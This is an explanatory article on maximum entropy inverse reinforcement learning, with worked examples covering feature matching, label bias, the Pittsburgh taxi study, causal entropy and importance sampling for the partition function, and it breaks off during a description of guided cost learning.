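# Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning from human demonstrations, and scoring the learned reward by normalized ground-truth reward

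## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone is trying to achieve from examples of their behavior. It expresses the goal as a reward function, which assigns each situation a number according to how good it is. The approach suits tasks such as driving, which people do easily but struggle to specify. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a widely used version, and researchers often test the reward it learns against one they wrote themselves.

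In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) test a real robot arm and a simulated one on carrying a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person. With the real arm, a participant moved it through each version of the task by hand three times, taking roughly sixteen seconds each time. The problem is to learn from these recordings how to judge paths that nobody recorded.

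A *state* describes the scene at one moment. In the simulated version, it consists of 109 numbers for the arm's joints and the objects' positions and orientations. An *action* is what the arm does next, such as a small turn of its joints. A *trajectory* is one complete run from start to goal, written as a sequence of states (and actions, where a method uses them). The simulated trajectories have 21 states each. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person supplies as an example of the task done well. A *policy* is a rule giving the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Each run of a policy produces a trajectory.

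People don't have preferences about the 109 numbers that make up a state, so the researchers reduce each state to four *features*: the cup's horizontal distance from the laptop, its horizontal distance from the person, its height above the table, and how upright it is. Someone has to choose this list before learning starts, and a feature left off it can't receive its own weight. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which uses the same cup, laptop and person, starts with eight candidates, adding the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. A language model then classifies each feature separately by whether ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome.

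The reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features, R(s) = θ·φ(s). Here φ(s) is the list of feature values, θ is the list of *reward weights*, and the dot means "multiply each feature by its weight and add up". The *return* of a trajectory is the total reward along it. Because the weights stay the same from state to state, one can add up the features first and apply the weights once:

R(τ) = Σ θ·φ(s) = θ·φ(τ)

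where τ is the trajectory, the sum runs over its states, and φ(τ) is the list of feature totals. (Some authors also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ at each step. The totals change, but the algebra doesn't.)

In an invented example, each feature is scaled from 0 to 1, with higher always better, so its total over 21 states is at most 21. A direct path has totals of 4 for the laptop, 12 for the person, 15 for the table and 19 for uprightness, while a detour has 11, 10, 14 and 18. If every weight is 1, the detour has the higher reward, 53 to 50. If the laptop's weight is changed to 0, the direct path has the higher reward, 46 to 42. The laptop's weight therefore determines whether the arm passes close to the laptop or avoids it, and the learner has to infer that weight from the demonstrations.

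Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a policy with the highest expected return. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from demonstrations, usually together with a description of how actions change states, and searches for the reward.

### Why not just copy the actions?

*Behavior cloning* skips the reward and uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the person's action in each demonstrated state. It is simple and often works. A well-known problem, explained in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), is that small errors accumulate. A slightly wrong action leads to a state slightly outside the demonstrations, where the policy has less data to draw on, so the next action is likely to be worse.

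They argue for learning a reward with the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy may include a rule to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. A reward for high speed limits and few stop signs still applies there. It can also be used for a machine with a different body, for which the expert's exact movements might be wrong. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about highway driving, where following a recorded path is useless because the traffic is different every time. They note that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

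*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that learning from recorded human demonstrations has solved tasks that competing reinforcement learning methods could not. It attributes failures of imitation to causes such as thin data coverage and training choices, rather than to supervised learning itself. To remedy drift away from the demonstrated states, an expert can label the states that the learner's own policy reaches, and the learner can train on those as well. A learned reward also has the coverage problem, since it may be badly wrong about states that no demonstration visited.

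Unlike a cloned policy, a learned reward directly assigns a number to any trajectory, so we can score trajectories nobody demonstrated and see which ones rank highest.

### Matching features

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out the basic problem of recovering a reward from optimal behavior. They characterized all the rewards that make a given policy optimal and found that the set is large. They called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in every version of the problem they studied. To choose among these rewards, they used a heuristic that favors one under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by as much as possible. A linear program can find such a reward efficiently.

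Abbeel and Ng changed the goal from recovering the person's reward to finding a policy that does as well under that reward as the person does. With this goal, one can avoid the degeneracy by using the feature totals.

Write μ(π) for the average feature totals of a policy π over many runs, and μ(E) for the average totals of the person (E for expert). These averages are called feature expectations. Let θ* be the person's true weights, which nobody else knows. The argument takes three lines:

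1. The person's expected return is the average of θ*·φ(τ) over their trajectories, which equals θ*·μ(E).
2. By the same step, the policy's expected return is θ*·μ(π).
3. If μ(π) = μ(E), the two returns are equal, whatever θ* is.

The proof never uses the value of θ*, so the guarantee covers every reward that is linear in the chosen features. It also holds approximately when its conditions are nearly met. If the two lists of averages differ by at most ε in Euclidean distance, and θ* has length at most 1, then the returns differ by at most ε. If the true reward is only roughly linear in the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in that approximation. Ziebart and colleagues add that matching is necessary as well as sufficient. It is necessary because, if the averages differ, weights that point along the difference will give the two behaviors different returns.

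Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a matching policy by alternating between two steps. It finds the weights under which the person outperforms every policy collected so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin falls below ε. A suitable mixture of the collected policies, which picks one at random at the start of each run and follows it throughout, comes within ε of the person's averages.

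This assumes that μ(E) is known, but in practice one estimates it from a handful of demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove a worst-case bound on how many are enough. For four features, a 90% chance of success and an error of 5% of the largest possible return, the bound is about 14,000 demonstrations. Their own experiment needed far fewer. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, a few of which carried a reward, the algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few sampled trajectories. A baseline that repeated the expert's action in states it had seen, and moved at random elsewhere, needed many more.

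The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the true reward was exactly linear in the 64 features the algorithm received and the baseline could not generalize from one cell to its neighbor. Still, it is a fair demonstration of how much a good list of features helps.

The guarantee also means that a policy matching a clumsy demonstrator's feature averages earns the same low return as the demonstrator.

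### What matching leaves open

None of this identifies the reward. In the extreme case, θ = 0, every trajectory has a return of zero, so every demonstration is optimal, but so is every other path the arm could take, including one that spills the coffee on the laptop. Matching features doesn't rule this reward out, because every policy is optimal under it, including one that matches the person's feature averages.

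Banning the all-zero reward removes only the most trivial answer. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) separate the remaining ambiguity into a harmless part and a harmful one. Some changes to a reward, such as multiplying it by a positive constant or adding potential shaping, never alter which policy is best. Other changes do, but perhaps only in states that no demonstration reached, where there is no data to distinguish the candidate rewards.

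Abbeel and Ng's second experiment, a highway simulator, illustrates this. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced each style recognizably. The learned weights mostly look sensible. For example, collisions get a weight of −0.08 when the driver was being nice and +0.23 when the driver was trying to hit other cars. In the fifth style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The learned policy matched this by spending all its time in the middle lane, but its weights penalize the right lane (−0.51) nearly twice as heavily as the left (−0.28), although nothing in the description of the style favors either side. Someone who read those weights as the driver's preferences would infer a dislike of the right lane that the driver may not have had. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

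Behavior is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the person always carries the cup past the laptop at a distance of 30 cm. A policy that passes at 10 cm half the time and at 50 cm the other half has the same average distance. If the averages of the other features also match, the two behaviors have equal expected return under every linear reward on these features. The laptop's owner would probably not consider them equally good, but capturing that difference would require another feature, such as "closer than 15 cm".

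Mixtures like this are hard to avoid when the demonstrator is imperfect. A policy that is optimal for some nonzero weights has average feature totals on the boundary of what the arm can achieve, while an imperfect person's averages usually fall inside that boundary. Mixing several optimal policies can match the person's averages, generally in many different ways, and Ziebart and colleagues point out that feature matching doesn't determine which mixture to choose. They instead use a single probability distribution over trajectories, in which a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its return.

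### The ground truth, and the procedure in four steps

If matching the demonstrated behavior doesn't determine the reward, we would like to compare the learned reward with the correct one. The *ground-truth reward* is the reward function that the experimenter treats as correct when scoring a learned one. It is available only when the experimenter has written it.

Abbeel and Ng ran one experiment with a known true reward and one without. In the grid experiment, they generated the true weights at random, so they could plot the learned policy's performance as a fraction of the expert's. In the highway experiment, they specified no true reward, and they state that they therefore cannot report results in terms of one. Even though an author of the paper did the driving, there was no formula to score against. They had only the driving behavior to compare, along with videos of it.

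For the coffee cup task, Merker and colleagues defined the ground truth by giving all four features a weight of 1. They told participants to pursue four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from electronics, and stay away from people. They did not say how much each objective counts, so the equal weighting was the experimenters' choice. The ground truth would still weight the two features equally for a participant who thought spilling coffee on the laptop was far worse than holding the cup too high.

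With a ground truth in hand, the test goes as follows. The numbers are from the simulated version of the coffee task.

1. Collect demonstrations. A simulated person supplies ten, then up to five more that concentrate on particular features.
2. Fit a reward. The software searches for the weights θ that make those demonstrations most probable under a model of how people choose trajectories.
3. Let the fitted reward choose. The researchers had set aside 10,000 of their 50,000 trajectories as a test pool. The software computes θ·φ(τ) for each one and keeps the 20 with the highest totals.
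4. Score the choices. The researchers average the ground-truth return of those 20 and rescale it by the range of returns in the pool.

The fitted weights affect the score only by determining which 20 trajectories rank highest, so two quite different rewards that pick the same 20 get the same score. The fitted weights are never compared with the true ones.

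## How maximum entropy turns demonstrations into reward weights

Ziebart and colleagues derived their exponential model by choosing the trajectory distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the demonstrated feature averages.

The *entropy* of a distribution P over trajectories is

H(P) = −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ)

where the sum runs over every possible trajectory and ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The principle of maximum entropy, which goes back to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, recommends the highest-entropy distribution among those that fit the known facts, because any other would favor some trajectories for reasons the facts don't supply. For the person who passes the laptop at an average of 30 cm, the maximum entropy distribution spreads over many distances, not just 10 cm and 50 cm.

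Gleave and Toyer mention a second justification, based on a game. A forecaster assigns probabilities to trajectories and receives a penalty of −ln P(τ) for the one that occurs, while an adversary picks the true distribution from those that fit the data. The maximum entropy distribution minimizes the forecaster's worst-case average penalty. This is a good argument for using it to predict trajectories, but a weaker one for using it to infer someone's preferences, since people don't necessarily choose in the way that is safest for a forecaster to assume.

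### Deriving the model

Write φ̄ for the average feature totals of the demonstrations. The problem is to maximize H(P) under two constraints: the model's average feature totals must equal φ̄, and the probabilities must add to one. The standard method attaches a number, a *Lagrange multiplier*, to each constraint and adds the constraints to the objective. With one multiplier per feature, collected in a list θ, and another multiplier λ for the probabilities, the objective becomes

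−Σ P(τ) ln P(τ) + θ·(Σ P(τ)φ(τ) − φ̄) + λ(Σ P(τ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

−ln P(τ) − 1 + θ·φ(τ) + λ = 0

So ln P(τ) equals θ·φ(τ) plus a constant that is the same for every trajectory. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add to one, gives

P(τ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·φ(τ))

Z is the *partition function*, a sum over all possible trajectories, including those nobody demonstrated.

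The original problem contains no reward, but θ·φ(τ) is exactly the return of a trajectory under a linear reward with weights θ, so Ziebart and colleagues treat the multipliers as reward weights. Gleave and Toyer call this reading "(somewhat) justified" because computing the resulting policy closely resembles ordinary planning with θ as the reward. Each weight is also the rate at which the maximum achievable entropy falls as the required average of its feature rises. A large weight therefore means that raising that average further would force the distribution to become much more selective.

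Under this model, two trajectories with equal returns are equally probable, and a trajectory with one more point of return than another is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable. Every possible trajectory has some probability, even a poor one, so an imperfect demonstration doesn't contradict the model. A person modeled this way is called *Boltzmann-rational*, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for the energies of gas molecules has the same form.

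Economists reached nearly the same formula by assuming that a person always picks the best option but knows things the observer doesn't, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If this hidden information adds a random amount to each option's value, drawn from a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme value distribution), the observer sees exponential choice probabilities. Gleave and Toyer instead describe the randomness as a way to model mistakes. We can't tell from the data which interpretation is right, but the difference matters for what a robot should do. If someone occasionally carries the cup close to the laptop by mistake, the robot should avoid doing the same, but if they had a reason that the features don't record, it's less clear that the robot should overrule them.

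### The same weights from maximum likelihood

In practice, software usually searches for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable, without mentioning entropy. This leads to the same place. Take the exponential model as given. The average log probability of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = θ·φ̄ − ln Z(θ)

The gradient says how L changes as each weight changes. The first term contributes φ̄. The second contributes

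Σ φ(τ) exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ) = Σ P(τ)φ(τ)

which is the model's own average feature totals. So

∇L(θ) = φ̄ − Σ P(τ)φ(τ)

or demonstrated features minus expected features. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still presents the method in this form. If the demonstrations keep farther from the laptop than the current model predicts, the laptop's weight goes up. The gradient is zero when the two averages are equal, which is the constraint we started from, so both methods find the same weights.

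Differentiating L again gives minus the covariance matrix of the feature totals under the model. The variance of any combination of features is at least zero, so L is concave and has no local maximum below its global maximum. Papers usually call the problem convex because they minimize −L. L is flat in some direction only if a combination of features has the same total on every possible trajectory, in which case no number of demonstrations could determine that combination's weight. This argument applies when the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that each action in a given state has only one possible result.

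The likelihood view also allows rewards that aren't linear in the features, such as a neural network's output. Gleave and Toyer note that the original entropy argument no longer applies to such rewards, though the method still seems to work well. *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial for the Python library imitation, uses a small grid where the true reward isn't linear in the agent's coordinates. A reward that was linear in those coordinates led to an average return of 116, while a network with one hidden layer reached 325, the same as the expert.

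### A fit by hand

Suppose only three trajectories are possible, and each is described by two features:

| Trajectory | Features | Times demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 6 |
| B | (0, 1) | 3 |
| C | (0, 0) | 1 |

The demonstrated average is φ̄ = (0.6, 0.3). At the initial weights θ = (0, 0), every return is zero, so each trajectory has probability 1/3 and the expected features are (0.333, 0.333). The gradient is (0.267, −0.033). The second weight first decreases because B appears in slightly less than 1/3 of the demonstrations.

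After a full step in that direction, θ = (0.267, −0.033), and the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.399, 0.296 and 0.306. The new gradient is (0.201, 0.004), so the next step will raise the second weight slightly. Raising A's weight took probability away from B, which is now slightly less likely than in the demonstrations.

We can also solve for the endpoint directly. C has a return of zero, so its probability is 1/Z. Setting this to 0.1 gives Z = 10. For A, exp(θ₁)/10 = 0.6, so θ₁ = ln 6 ≈ 1.79. For B, exp(θ₂)/10 = 0.3, so θ₂ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. These weights reproduce the demonstrated frequencies exactly, which is possible only because there are so few trajectories.

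The weights depend heavily on which other trajectories were possible. If we add a fourth possible trajectory, D, with features (1, 1), and nobody demonstrates it, the demonstrated average is still (0.6, 0.3), but the weights become ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 and ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85. The second feature now counts as bad. This is reasonable in a way, because if both features were good, D would be the best trajectory available, and the person never chose it. But the same ten demonstrations can then support opposite conclusions about a feature, depending on what the researcher assumes the person could have done. The fit is also no longer exact, since the model gives D a probability of 18% although it was never demonstrated.

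### When the weights run away

If the single demonstration of C is removed from the three-trajectory example, the demonstrated average becomes (0.667, 0.333). To match it exactly, the model would have to give C a probability of zero, which it can approach but never reach because an exponential is always positive. At θ = (4.20, 3.51), C has a probability of 1%. At θ = (6.50, 5.81), it has 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction in C's probability adds 2.30 to both weights and increases the likelihood a little, so the search never reaches a maximum. The difference between the weights stays at ln 2 ≈ 0.69 because A is still twice as common as B, but their size depends on when the software stops.

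This can happen in real fits. In the imitation tutorial, researchers fitted the network to only ten sampled trajectories. The overall size of the network's weights grew from 20 to 35 to 51 over the last 500 training steps, while its largest error in predicted state visits stayed at about 0.51. When they fitted it to the expert's exact average behavior, the corresponding sizes were 18, 20 and 22. (The size of a network's weights isn't the same thing as the size of its reward, but steady growth without any improvement in fit is a warning sign.)

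The usual remedy is *regularization*, which subtracts a penalty for large weights. Ziebart and colleagues use a method that acts like an ℓ1 penalty, a constant c times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With this penalty, the feature averages under the best weights can differ from the demonstrated averages by up to c on each feature. This is reasonable when the demonstrated averages come from a small sample and are uncertain. In the example without C, c = 0.05 gives weights of (1.82, 1.04), while c = 0.01 gives (3.49, 2.78). Both rank A above B and B above C, but the size of the weights depends more on the researcher's choice of c than on anything the person did.

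Size is partly a convention even without this problem. Merker and colleagues write the model with a *rationality coefficient* β, which says how strongly choices follow reward (and they go on to allow a separate β for each feature):

P(τ) ∝ exp(β θ·φ(τ))

At β = 0, choices don't depend on the reward. At a high β, the person nearly always picks the best trajectory. Only the product βθ affects the probabilities, so in the original example, assuming β = 2 instead of 1 halves the weights from (1.79, 1.10) to (0.90, 0.55) and predicts the same behavior. Rescaling the weights this way doesn't change their ratio or the ranking of trajectories. It does mean that one can't tell whether a person has strong preferences but chooses carelessly, or has weaker preferences but chooses carefully.

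### What the probabilities describe

MaxEnt IRL maximizes the entropy of a distribution over trajectories and produces a single list of reward weights. Gammelli and colleagues give formulas for this in their textbook, but they mistakenly introduce the method as a search for a distribution over reward functions.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning produces a distribution over reward functions. It starts with a prior probability for every possible θ, multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrations under that θ, and rescales the result. It differs from MaxEnt in how it responds to more data. Suppose the person in the example gives 1,000 demonstrations, with A, B and C appearing 600, 300 and 100 times. The MaxEnt weights and the spread of the trajectory distribution stay the same, because the person is as inconsistent as before. The Bayesian distribution over θ becomes much narrower,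 because we now know the weights more precisely.

A MaxEnt fit gives a single estimate of the reward with no measure of its uncertainty, so a fit that spreads its probability widely does not indicate doubt about the reward. The Bayesian version does measure this uncertainty, but Gleave and Toyer report that the method has been difficult to scale beyond small problems with few states.

### Computing the gradient without listing paths

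The gradient requires average feature totals over every possible trajectory. With four actions per step and 20 steps, there are about 1.1 trillion action sequences. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by using the fact that many paths share the same remaining stretch. For deterministic dynamics, their algorithm works as follows:

1. **Backward pass.** Set Z = 1 at the destination. Working backward, compute Z(s, a) = exp(R(s))·Z(s′) for each action a in state s, where s′ is the next state. Add these up over the actions to get Z(s), the sum of the exponentiated returns of all paths that continue from s.
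2. **Choice probabilities.** The probability of an action is its share of that sum, P(a|s) = Z(s, a)/Z(s).
3. **Forward pass.** Put a probability of 1 on the starting state and pass it along according to the choice probabilities, one step at a time. Adding up over time gives D(s), the expected number of visits to each state.
4. **Gradient.** The expected feature totals are Σ D(s)φ(s). Subtract them from φ̄, adjust θ, and start again.

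On a grid of 100 states, the backward pass for 20 steps takes about 8,000 small updates instead of a trillion sums. The algorithm still needs a table of all the states. A robot arm's joint angles vary continuously, so its states can't all be listed, and researchers working with such arms estimate Z from samples.

A small example from the 2008 paper shows the calculation. Three equally good routes lead to a destination. At the start, the driver takes either route 3 or a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2. If every return is zero, each completed route contributes exp(0) = 1. Working backward from the destination gives Z = 2 at the fork and Z = 2 + 1 = 3 at the start. The driver therefore heads for the fork with probability 2/3 and takes route 3 with probability 1/3. The probability splits evenly at the fork, so each of the three routes has probability 1/3.

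### Label bias

Earlier methods, including the Bayesian one of Ramachandran and Amir (2007), modeled each action separately. An action's probability grew exponentially with the return of the best path that begins with it. In the three-route example, the best routes after each initial choice are equally good, so each choice gets 50%. One choice leads to a fork between routes 1 and 2, which get 25% each, while route 3 gets 50%, although all three routes are equally good. The probabilities are different on the return trip because the roads branch in different places.

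This is known as *label bias*, a term from research on labeling sequences such as the words in a sentence. Each junction divides probability only among its own branches, so a path with many junctions tends to lose probability. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the path with the highest reward may therefore not be the most probable.

The action-based model also distorts the learned reward weights. Suppose drivers use the three routes equally often. The model can fit this behavior only by giving route 3 a return ln 2 ≈ 0.69 lower than the others, which wrongly implies that drivers dislike route 3.

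The MaxEnt answer isn't always more realistic, though. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small roundabout they use, most drivers would think of them as one route, and the better prediction would be 25 percent for each of them and 50 percent for the third route. MaxEnt IRL treats every distinct path as a separate option, however similar the paths are, so splitting one option into many near-copies increases its total probability.

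### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS data they collected from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The data covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The road network had over 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible transitions. They described each route with 22 feature counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns.

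They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, circular or noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and destination.

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | n/a |
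| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | n/a |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | n/a |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The margin over the best rival is statistically significant but small, at about one percentage point of distance, and a model that picks the fastest road already gets 72%. The difference in log probability is more impressive. On a typical trip, the MaxEnt model gives the driver's actual route about 2.9 times as much probability as the action-based model does. Avoiding label bias should help most on this measure.

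To speed up the fitting, they compared each demonstrated route only with a fixed set of "reasonably good paths" rather than every possible path. As the example with trajectory D shows, a choice like this can affect the weights.

All three measures compare predicted routes with the routes drivers took. The drivers' true reward was unknown, so the learned reward couldn't be scored against it. The learned weights can still be inspected. Converted into seconds, they include a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which discourages routes made of many short segments. The study couldn't establish whether the drivers would have agreed with that figure.

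The same approach now works on a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust describe how Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and report that route quality improved by 16–24% worldwide. They believe this is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning.

### When actions have random results

On a road network, turning left takes you left. In many other tasks, the same action can have different results, so a trajectory depends partly on luck. The 2008 paper deals with this by multiplying the exponential by the probabilities of the outcomes along the way:

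P(τ) ≈ exp(θ·φ(τ))/Z × (product of the outcome probabilities)

Ziebart and colleagues presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behavior. The formula can be very inaccurate when that effect is large.

Gleave and Toyer give an example with a safe path and a shortcut that fails half the time. With returns invented for illustration, the safe path earns 1, and the shortcut earns 2 if it works and −100 if it fails. The safe path has a weight of exp(1) ≈ 2.72, the successful shortcut has ½·exp(2) ≈ 3.69, and the failed shortcut has almost none. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the model predicts that 58% of people take the shortcut and succeed, 42% take the safe path, and almost nobody fails. No real group could behave like this, because half of those who try the shortcut will fail. The shortcut's expected return is −49, so a sensible person would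 avoid it. In effect, the formula lets people choose the successful outcome, with its return reduced by only ln 2.

In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) fixed this by maximizing a different entropy. The entropy of a whole trajectory includes uncertainty about both the person's actions and how those actions turn out. Maximizing the total favors some actions just because their results are unpredictable. *Causal entropy* counts only the uncertainty in each action, given what has happened up to that point, because a person choosing an action doesn't yet know its outcome.

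The solution is a recursion, which starts from the last step and works backward:

Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first sum runs over possible next states and the second over actions. Q is the value of taking an action, and V is the value of being in a state. Replacing the second line with a plain maximum over actions would give value iteration, the standard method for finding an optimal policy, so this version is often called *soft value iteration*.

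The first line contains the important change from the 2008 backward pass. The old method averages the exponentiated values of the possible next states, which lets one excellent outcome outweigh a disastrous one. It gives the shortcut a value of ln(½e² + ½e⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 1.31, higher than the safe path's 1. The new method averages the values themselves, which gives the shortcut −49, so the probability of taking it is about e⁻⁵⁰. The two methods agree when every action has only one result, because there is nothing to average.

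The 2010 paper also includes an early test against a known reward. In a helicopter simulator, the researchers generated five clumsy hovering flights by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller. They learned a cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) from these flights and found the best controller for it. Under the original cost, this controller did better than the demonstrations. Maximum margin planning, the rival method, did badly because no cost function made the clumsy flights optimal. The result is encouraging, but the original cost was quadratic and the learner had features of exactly that form, so the theory guarantees that the learned controller is at least as good as the demonstrations.

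Feature matching and maximum likelihood also differ when actions have random outcomes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the two agree given unlimited demonstrations, but that with a finite number they differ by a term that measures how lucky the demonstrator was with those outcomes. Feature matching with causal entropy is still a convex problem, but maximum likelihood generally isn't, so a search using it may get stuck in a local optimum.

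Feature matching can also fail when demonstrators are lucky. If three people all take the shortcut and all succeed, their average success rate is 100%, which no policy can match, so the weights again grow without bound. The 2010 paper suggests avoiding this by using the demonstrations to learn which actions people choose, but calculating the average features from the known outcome probabilities.

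### How fast the estimate improves

With only a few demonstrations, the averages in φ̄ are unreliable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out how quickly the resulting error shrinks for linear rewards. They measure the distance between trajectory distributions by *KL divergence*, the average log ratio between the probabilities that two distributions assign, which is zero when they are identical. Both the excess KL divergence and the squared error in the weights fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for the excess error fell only as 1/√n, so reducing the bound to a hundredth took 10,000 times as many demonstrations, rather than 100 times as many. They also prove that, for deterministic dynamics and a person who follows the model, no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

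Suppose the true probabilities in the A, B and C example are 60%, 30% and 10%. The true first weight is then 1.79, and the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 1.08 with 10 demonstrations, 0.34 with 100 and 0.11 with 1,000. The estimate from ten demonstrations is therefore rough, and the formula understates the error for such a small sample. There is a 35% chance that C doesn't appear in ten demonstrations, and then the unregularized weights are infinite. The theorem avoids this by limiting the size of the weights in advance and requiring n to be large enough.

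The error measure for the weights counts mistakes more heavily in directions where the features vary a lot than in directions where they barely vary. If the cup stays almost equally upright on every plausible path, the reward weight on uprightness could be far off without adding much to the error. This does little harm while the robot performs the same task, but it could matter a great deal if someone used the reward in a setting where cups tip over easily.

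*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) obtains a similar rate for adversarial imitation learning, which trains a reward to distinguish the person's behavior from the learner's while the learner tries to earn more of that reward. The method doesn't require linear rewards or known dynamics, but the learner has to practice in the environment. The error falls as 1/N + 1/K, for N demonstrations and K practice runs. To reach an error of ε, the method needs on the order of 1/ε of each, while comparable methods without this regularization need on the order of 1/ε². However, this error is a gap in the regularized training objective, so a small value doesn't mean that the learned reward is close to the true one.

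Two papers from December 2025 study more flexible rewards. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) proves error bounds for a reward reconstructed by least squares. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) develops estimators for quantities that depend on the reward, without assuming a particular formula for it. Both need a rule for choosing among rewards that explain the behavior equally well, so their precision applies to the reward that the rule selects.

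More demonstrations remove only sampling error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result still holds if the person doesn't follow the exponential model, but the weights then converge to the ones that best fit the person's behavior, which may not describe what the person wants. The theorem also assumes that the software finds the exact best fit, so it must compute the exact expected features for any weights it tries. The backward and forward passes can do this for a road map, but not for the robot arm.

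## Estimating the partition function when trajectories cannot be listed

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) gives an exact algorithm for Z whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the longest demonstration, but it still needs a table of all the states. The simulated arm in the coffee task has seven joints, so even with only 100 positions for each, the table would need 10¹⁴ entries. Because the joints move continuously, Z is an integral over trajectories instead of a sum. Gleave and Toyer point out that computing Z is equivalent to solving a full reinforcement learning problem for the current reward, and Z changes whenever the weights do.

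### Sampling instead of summing

The usual way around this is *importance sampling*. Choose a distribution q that can produce trajectories and whose probability (or density) q(τ) is known for each one. Then multiply and divide by q:

Z = ∫ exp(R(τ)) dτ = ∫ [exp(R(τ))/q(τ)] q(τ) dτ

The right-hand side is the average of exp(R(τ))/q(τ) over trajectories drawn from q. So we can draw M trajectories, give each an importance weight w(τ) = exp(R(τ))/q(τ), and take the average:

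Z ≈ (1/M) Σ w(τ)

Dividing by q(τ) corrects for how often q produces each trajectory. The same importance weights also estimate the expected features in the gradient, as Σ w(τ)φ(τ) / Σ w(τ). The estimate of Z is correct on average if q can produce every possible trajectory, but an estimate from a small sample can be far off.

At the fitted reward weights, trajectories A, B and C have exponentiated returns of 6, 3 and 1, so Z is exactly 10. If q is uniform, each has probability 1/3, and the importance weights are 18, 9 and 3. If three draws give B, C and C, the estimate of Z is (9 + 3 + 3)/3 = 5, half the true value. B has 9/15 of the total importance weight, so the estimated expected features are (0, 0.6). The demonstrated average is (0.6, 0.3), so the estimated gradient is (0.6, −0.3). The exact gradient is zero at the fitted reward weights, so a step along the estimated gradient moves them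 away from the correct values.

Such errors partly cancel if the software draws a new sample at every step. But if it keeps the same three draws, the first weight grows forever, because none of them has the first feature and the first component of the gradient therefore stays at 0.6 whatever the reward weights are.

Three uniform draws miss A about 30% of the time, and ten miss it less than 2%. But if one in a million random robot arm motions carries the cup sensibly, 1,000 draws will almost certainly include none that do.

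With a better q that gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, every importance weight would be 10, and a single draw would give Z exactly. The gradient would still be noisy, since one draw can't represent the average features. In general, the best q for estimating Z is proportional to exp(R(τ)), which is the model's own distribution. But we would need Z to write that distribution down, and the distribution changes as the reward does.

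### Guided cost learning

Earlier sampling methods used a fixed q, either uniform or concentrated near the demonstrations. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, instead made q follow the reward as it changed. They used a policy as q and alternated between three steps:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and add the resulting trajectories to the sample.
2. Update the reward with the estimated gradient, using all the trajectories collected so far.
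3. Improve the policy slightly under the new reward.

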